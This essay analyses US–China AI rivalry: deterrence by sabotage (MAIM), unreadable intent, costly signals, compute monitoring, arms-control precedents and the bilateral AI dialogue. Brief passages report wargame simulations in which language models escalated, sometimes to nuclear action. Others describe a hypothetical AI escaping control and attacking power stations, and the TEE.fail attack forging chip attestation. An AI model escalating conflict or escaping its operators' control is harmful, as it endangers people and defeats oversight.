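The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM states would act before the danger arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to put underground, AI companies' security is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. If the threat worked, neither side would attempt a recursion, and both would have a reason to negotiate limits they could check.

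The proposal would turn civilian data centres into potential military targets. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. They also wanted states to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, to avoid attacking sites that only serve consumers. But one site can serve consumers and train a dangerous model at the same time. An attack on the Memphis site, for instance, would stop the work of several companies, whichever one had caused the alarm.

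### Does sabotage need the missing knowledge?

The most serious objection to MAIM is that a state has to know what is happening inside a rival's programme before deciding whether to sabotage it. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They attack, China retaliates, and the two countries end up in a conflict. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new kind of model, and China gets superintelligence before anyone tries to stop it.

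Watching chips and buildings would not be enough to prevent either mistake. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by how much the company had done with less equipment. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to notice in time, or from one of several laboratories working at different sites. Spying could make matters worse, because information about how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spy's own country get there.

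MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the same assumption behind threats of this kind, that there is a level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. Even good detection could produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a state watches 20 large sites, one of which is running a secret recursion. If its spies had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the recursion and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the other sites, they would raise about 2.8 alarms on average, of which only about a third would be correct.

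MAIM's red line is an activity, so a state could enforce it without knowing a rival's intent. But the activity is also hard to identify. An AI system doing research has to write code, run experiments and train new models, and a company's programmers do the same things with AI's help. The methods for telling training from inference would not show whether people were still directing the work.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react, and they recommend inspections and regular talks to reduce mistakes. They are right about the danger of racing, but mistakes made under MAIM are much harder to undo. A government that races because it has misread its rival wastes money and worsens the spiral, while one that bombs a data centre because of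 a misreading may start a war. The case for MAIM therefore weakens as states see less of what their rivals are doing.

Critics also doubt that the threat would be believed. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The attack might fail, or the victim might rebuild its data centres elsewhere or retaliate. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if laboratories became very good at resisting covert sabotage and cyber attacks, only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

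Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could still be useful if it only slowed a determined rival. They also argue that a rival which protected its AI projects from sabotage, ignored requests for openness and refused to negotiate would have given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This seems their weakest argument, because any state whose rivals have threatened to attack its data centres has good reason to protect them. Protecting them is no better evidence of hostility than putting missiles in silos. Refusing all talks would be more informative, but a state might also refuse them because it saw the threat as blackmail.

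### When capability alone is frightening

Another objection to worrying about unreadable intent is that reading it correctly might not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if superintelligence gave its owner power over every other country, American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even an honest promise might not bind the next American president.

Suppose, in the decision example, that holding back against a peaceful rival leads to a loss of 3 instead of 0, because the rival would gain a lead that a later government could abuse. Racing still leads to a loss of 2 against a peaceful rival and 4 against a hostile one, so it is better in both cases. The probability of hostility no longer affects the choice, so even perfect intelligence about the rival's intent would not change it.

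*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument by comparing the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In its model of the standoff, a state should strike first only if the value of winning exceeds a threshold:

threshold = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from making the attempt. If π is 0.1, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the threshold is 9,100. Without retaliation, it would be 100. A state with a secure arsenal can therefore wait fairly safely, even if it doesn't trust its enemy. In the paper's model of the AGI race, states have no such protection, because the loser can't retaliate against a winner that dominates it completely. The loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI.

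That conclusion depends on the assumption that AGI brings complete domination. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection with Kreps and Brundage. He doesn't think AGI would let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every missile. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the internet. If he is right, *D* stays large, and a country that lost the race could still deter an invasion.

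The lead might also be small or short-lived. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become a huge advantage once AI was doing the research. Nobody has yet seen AI fully take over the work of improving AI, so neither side can cite an example.

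Leaders may act on what they fear even if Fearon is right about the weapons. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will shape the risk of attack whatever the technology can do. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider two motives for a preventive attack: securing the advantages of AGI and denying them to a rival. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they note that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a government into taking a similar risk.

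The argument that capability alone frightens rivals is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that gives one country a decisive lead. It is much weaker for today's targeting systems and cyber tools, which can do great damage without leaving the other side helpless. Intent also matters again if racing is itself dangerous. If a state that holds back loses 3 against a peaceful rival and 10 against a hostile one, and the danger of losing control of the AI raises the losses from racing to 5 and 7, the state should race only if it thinks the chance of hostility is above 40 per cent.

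### Too little fear

Ambiguity can also help a hostile state, which could build openly for years without causing alarm. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is hostile would see a commercial-looking build-out, raise that estimate to about 21 per cent and hold back. About one time in five, the state would be hostile and holding back would be a serious mistake. Britain was too slow to worry about Hitler even though it had much better evidence than this.

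Wildeford and Delaney think China and the United States might each fail to recognise the other's bid for a decisive lead, because most governments still see training AI as a normal commercial activity. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. They note that this disbelief may make preventive war less likely, even if it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

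Leaders in Washington and Beijing already distrust each other, so they seem more likely to fear each other too much than too little. A country that sees the stronger AI power as its protector may be more prone to fear it too little.

### Does trade calm rivals?

The shared models, customers and suppliers that make a state's intent for AI hard to read also make a conflict over AI expensive for both the United States and China. American companies want to sell chips to China, Chinese factories supply much of the world's electronics, and both countries depend on advanced chips from Taiwan. If China attacked an American data centre, it might disrupt companies that buy Chinese goods.

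Trade probably dampens a spiral when both sides expect it to continue, but it does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914. Dependence can also frighten a government that expects its rival to cut it off. Japan relied heavily on American oil, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after Washington stopped the supply.

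That expectation looks weak for advanced chips, since Washington keeps changing which sales it allows and China is trying to build its own. Each step towards self-sufficiency protects China from American pressure and reduces what China would lose in a conflict. Nobody seems to have measured how much commercial interdependence restrains either government on AI, so it would be unwise to rely on that restraint.

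### Is the US–China rivalry a spiral?

A pure spiral would end if each state could be sure that the other wanted only to be safe. In a real conflict of aims, at least one state wants something the other can't accept, so better information would not end the conflict. It could even make the conflict worse by confirming a government's suspicions.

China's public statements and actions also lead Rendall and colleagues to doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also worry that the story could become self-fulfilling.

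This is evidence against the claim that China is already racing for superintelligence, though it can't rule out a secret project. It is not yet evidence of a spiral, which needs two sides reacting to each other. If China is not racing, the United States is so far reacting mainly to a race that it imagines, and a spiral over superintelligence is still something to avoid.

Signs of action and reaction are clearer elsewhere. China is pushing for its own chips under American export controls, and American officials cite Chinese progress when they ask for fewer rules at home. But an expansionist China would also want its own chips, and an America bent on dominance would also want fewer rules, so the same events could be explained by either reaction or ambition.

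Some American and Chinese aims do conflict. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, while the United States sells Taiwan weapons. Neither government has misunderstood the other about this, although each may misjudge how far the other would go. And if the White House literally means its demand for unchallenged technological dominance, China can't be equally secure, however peaceful American intentions are.

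The real dispute and the spiral can make each other worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, partly because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese military exercise near Taiwan might then look like a threat to American AI as well as to the island, and American efforts to protect chip supplies might look to Beijing like preparations to keep Taiwan separate permanently.

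The US-China rivalry therefore looks like a real conflict over Taiwan and global influence, made worse by mutual fear about AI. The evidence is too thin to say how much each contributes. Seeing how one side responds when the other makes a concession would help, since a frightened state should relax at least a little and an expansionist one should take advantage. The licensed sales of H200 chips to China were a small test of this kind, but either kind of state could have reasons not to buy them.

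## How can a state show that its AI is not a threat?

The chip sales were also a poor way for Washington to show goodwill. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump wants China to get only "older chips" and says China will make its own if America sells it none. A United States seeking permanent supremacy could also sell old chips to discourage China from making its own. To reassure Beijing, Washington would have to do something that a country seeking supremacy would refuse to do.

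### Costly signals

The political scientist James Fearon set out the best-known theory of costly signals in a 1997 article. He described two ways for leaders to make a threat believable. They can sink costs, which means spending something they can't get back whatever happens next, for instance by sending an army to the border. Or they can tie their hands by making a public promise that would lose them support only if they broke it.

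Fearon was writing about resolve, and sunk costs suit resolve well, because the state that cares more about an island will spend more to show it. Peaceful intent is harder to show in this way. A peaceful state that wins its rival's trust avoids an arms race, but a hostile state that wins it gets an unprepared victim, which may be worth more. These invented numbers show the problem:

| | Peaceful state | Hostile state |
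|---|---|---|
| Gain from winning the rival's trust | 5 | 8 |
| Cost of an expensive gesture | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of giving up the means of a surprise attack | 3 | 9 |

Only the hostile state would pay for the expensive gesture, and if the price fell to 4, both states would. No price would attract the peaceful state alone. Giving up the means of a surprise attack would distinguish the two states, because the peaceful state would lose 3 to gain 5, while the hostile state would lose 9 to gain 8. An observer should therefore ask how much a hostile state would have lost by making the gesture, which may have little to do with how much the state that made it lost.

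### When is it safe to reassure a rival?

A state that gives up the means of attack may also make itself vulnerable. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offence and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

Montgomery is less hopeful than Jervis, who thought the world would be doubly stable if defensive forces could be told apart from offensive ones and had the advantage. Montgomery argues that a defensive advantage encourages every state to adopt defensive forces, so having them reveals little about a state's intent, and a peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out. If attack has the advantage, even a small concession may be dangerous. When the two are balanced, a state can move some money from tanks to fortifications, which reduces its ability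 to invade others without leaving it vulnerable.

Montgomery's cases include Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts. When the Soviet Union announced in May 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. A state that closed a military AI laboratory would face the same objection, because it could move the laboratory's engineers and chips to other work within weeks.

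General-purpose models fail Montgomery's first condition, because the same model can help both attackers and defenders. Nobody can be sure whether they meet the second. If a model finds software flaws, for example, the speed at which the defender repairs them may determine which side gains more. That could change with the next model, so a concession that was safe this year might be dangerous a year later.

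But Montgomery's result is about reassurance without risk, and some states can accept some risk. Gorbachev could withdraw tanks from Eastern Europe knowing that Soviet nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. The United States and China have nuclear weapons too, so they could probably make larger concessions on AI than the theory suggests, as long as AI does not threaten those weapons.

### What could a state offer?

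*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, applies costly signals to AI and describes four kinds of cost. Public promises to test models would tie a government's hands, and building large test facilities would sink costs. The sender keeps paying instalment costs, such as accounting for the use of AI chips year after year. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them later through its own actions. For example, money spent on making models easier to interpret may eventually produce a better model.

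Most of these signals are better evidence of care than of peaceful intent. A state that planned to use AI in an attack would also want well-tested models that its officers could understand. Imbrie and colleagues also discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a competitor had released something similar. Anthropic gave up an early lead by waiting, which was reasonable evidence that it did not want to start a commercial race, but Beijing could learn almost nothing from this about the Pentagon's intentions.

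A public promise constrains a leader only if someone can punish the leader for breaking it. An American president who broke a promise to keep AI out of a certain weapon might face hearings in Congress, if Congress found out. Xi Jinping has fewer critics at home who could punish him. Voters and nationalists may also be more willing to punish a leader for weakness than for building a weapon, which would make public commitments more useful for threats than for promises of restraint.

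Published test results have a different weakness. Hickey notes that anyone can test a publicly available model, so sharing the results gives away few secrets. A hostile state could therefore lose little by sharing them too. Results for unreleased and military models matter more. Hickey gives the example of a test showing that a model can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. A rival would badly want to know this, but the state that ran the test would have good reason to keep it secret.

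Hickey also proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", under which states would test each other's models, much as the original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. He thinks allies might be the first to try it. An outside tester could learn a lot about what a model can do, but a suspicious government would still wonder whether it had seen the best model and what somebody might later fine-tune the model to do.

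Giving up a particular weapon could be a much stronger signal. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Yet Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that the Soviet side had not believed a word of Nixon's announcement. American laboratories went on studying dangerous microbes for defence and medicine, and Moscow could not verify that the weapons work had stopped. A state that renounced using AI to track missile submarines would give up one of the most threatening military uses of AI, but its rival would find the promise at least as hard to verify.

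### Monitoring by agreement

States could instead agree to let each other check their AI development. Daley describes a demanding example in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy.

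A list of chips is useful because it limits what a state could train in secret. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and that a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training. A secret cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, while 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. If inspectors could account for all but 10,000 of a country's chips, they could rule out a secret run that reached the threshold in much less than 290 days.

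The limit would weaken over time. Daley points out that better algorithms could let a developer build the kind of model the agreement was meant to warn of while staying under the threshold. A state could also split a training run between several companies or countries.

Hardware attestation would make the records harder to fake. Each chip would hold a secret key that its owner could not read. The chip would calculate a short digital fingerprint of the software it was running, and perhaps of the model's weights, then sign it with the key. An inspector with the matching public key could check that the record came from that chip and that nobody had changed it. With the right cryptography, the inspector might learn how much computation a run used without seeing the model.

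Some chips can already sign statements about their own configuration, which cloud customers use to check that a machine is secure. But in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security firm described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With those keys, the researchers could forge such statements, including for systems with Nvidia's AI chips. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which a government evading an agreement would have.

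| What the inspector wants to know | Demonstrated | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | Satellites find large sites, and sales data link most frontier chips to owners | A complete list that includes smuggled and home-made chips |
| Whether the chips are training a model | Classifiers work well in tests, but less well against some disguises | Reliable detection across a whole country that is trying to evade it |
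| Whether the records are genuine | Chips can sign statements about their configuration | Records of a whole training run that a state with the chips in its hands could not forge |
| That the check reveals nothing else | Researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks | The same protection across a full agreement, against a state |
| What the model is for | Nothing | Any method that does not read the content of the work |

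Even if all the technical problems were solved, the records would prove only the size of a training run. A signed statement that a company had used 3 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 chips could describe a model for online retail or one for planning air strikes. The fine-tuning that adapted a model for military use might not appear in the records. A fine-tuning job of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the example, would take 1,000 chips about three days. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would force companies to declare many ordinary commercial jobs.

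Daley presents declared training runs as a way for each side to avoid surprise, and does not claim that they would reveal intent. He thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. An inspector would also have to notice an undeclared run before it finished. Daley writes that once somebody had trained and copied the model, discovering the run would still provide information but would come too late to serve as a warning.

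### What else would inspectors learn?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that sometimes no level of access can prove compliance without endangering the state that allows it. Two states may then keep arming even though each would prefer to stop.

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons within the year, largely in secret, and then obstructed United Nations inspectors for years. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear what the inspectors might learn. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, and newspapers soon reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. In 2003 the United States invaded, mainly citing weapons that Iraq no longer had. Giving up those weapons did not help Iraq, because it never managed to prove that it had done so.

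Daley expects AI to make the trade-off worse, because the tools that detect a forbidden run can also extract secrets from apparently harmless records. Signed totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Reports of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers would be in a war. An analyst could combine these records with data on power use, satellite images and job advertisements. A government would also have to consider what its rival might learn from the stored records using much better AI in ten years.

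A government that fears spying could start a loop by restricting the data it shares. Its rival would then be less sure that it is complying, and the rival's politicians would demand more intrusive checks, which would make the first government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

How much proof is enough can be a political question, as a 1963 negotiation over banning nuclear tests shows. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

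His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the answer the inspector needs from everything else and lets the inspected state check what it gave away. He admits that this is unproven against a state. He also wants scientists from both sides to test such systems before governments fix their positions. The group that did this for nuclear tests took two decades, which may be too long for AI.

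The loop seems easiest to avoid if inspectors ask very few questions. A monthly yes-or-no answer on whether anyone had started a training run above a high compute threshold would reveal much less than detailed logs, but it would also do much less to reassure a government worried about fine-tuning.

### Limits on what states do

Vaynman and Volpe suggested limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they have. The main example so far is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement did not require either country to give up a model or admit inspectors.

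The statement covers only the decision itself. AI may still sort satellite images, warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply accept its recommendation. Neither country could check the software in the other's command bunkers.

The statement is very weak evidence of peaceful intent. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, and hardly any leader, even one planning a conventional attack, would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. For the same reason, states might follow the rule without inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.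 Those models are now old, but a later study of 12 newer ones found similar dangers. These dangers give both hostile and peaceful governments a reason to keep such systems away from the launch decision.

Rules of behaviour are easier to enforce when the other side can see violations. The American and Chinese militaries have rules for ships and aircraft that meet at sea, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they reviewed them again in November. A pilot can tell when another aircraft has come too close, and in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years. That count shows that violations were visible, but not that the rules prevented them.

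Rules for military AI could copy this by applying to what a system does, so that no one has to decide whether a model is civilian or military. A rule that drones must keep a certain distance from foreign warships would apply whether a person or a model was steering. A rule against planting access tools in power grids would be harder to enforce, but the victim would have a chance of finding them.

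### Is the missile treaty a good model?

Hickey's model for agreements on AI is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched crews destroy them.

They also had to solve a problem like the one with AI. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector.

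AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers are developing methods to work out what models are doing from their internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept. Better methods might reveal that someone had trained a model specially for targeting, but they could not distinguish a general-purpose model in a hospital from an identical copy in an air force headquarters.

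The treaty was also easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. It abolished a whole class of weapon, so a single missile was a violation, but no government is going to abolish general-purpose models. Cutting up a missile destroyed it for good, whereas a state could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a drive.

Hickey recognises some of these difficulties. He thinks the idea of inspecting data centres needs more work before anyone can judge it, and that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was using, because software is easy to change. He still makes four proposals. States could set red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves, and share more test results. They could use AI to get more information from satellites and other remote sensors, which he considers the most promising approach. They could also limit the weapons that AI controls.

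Limiting the weapons looks more useful for reassurance, because it is closest to what the INF Treaty did. Inspectors can count launchers and long-range drones without knowing anything about the software inside. But these limits would do nothing about cyber operations, which need no launcher.

Even under the INF Treaty, the United States and Russia disagreed about a missile's range, which is a much simpler matter than an AI model's purpose. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia later insisted that the missile's range was below the limit, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

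### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have started with a far less demanding step, a dialogue on AI. They held their first in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to continue the AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

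*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could make accidents less likely, but a state would want safe models whatever it planned to do with them.

The dialogue had produced little by late November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had announced an agreement on military decisions after Shenzhen, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it.

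*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the China–US AI dialogue. Three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article by Abiri (2026) for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

Lonergan prefers to judge the dialogue as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that they are less likely to escalate by accident. She does not consider it arms control, because it would restrain neither country's AI and includes no verification or enforcement. Her standard is fair, but the dialogue could meet it without either government learning much about the other's intentions.

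A channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. China suspended the talks on maritime safety in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks did not resume until 2024. Trade officials run the AI dialogue, so a quarrel over tariffs might interrupt it too. The two militaries have separate talks on crisis communication, held in Washington in early November, but it is unclear whether an AI alert would reach them.

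The incident channel could still provide one informative signal. Suppose the United States told China that an American AI system had escaped its operators' control and was attacking Chinese power stations. If the message came after the power failed, China could not tell whether it was an honest warning or an excuse. If it came before then and included the details Chinese engineers needed to stop the attack, an accident would be a much more likely explanation than a deliberate attack, because an attacker would seldom want to help its victim. A patient attacker might sacrifice a small operation to win trust for a larger one, so China would learn more from one warning that prevented serious damage than from several about minor faults.
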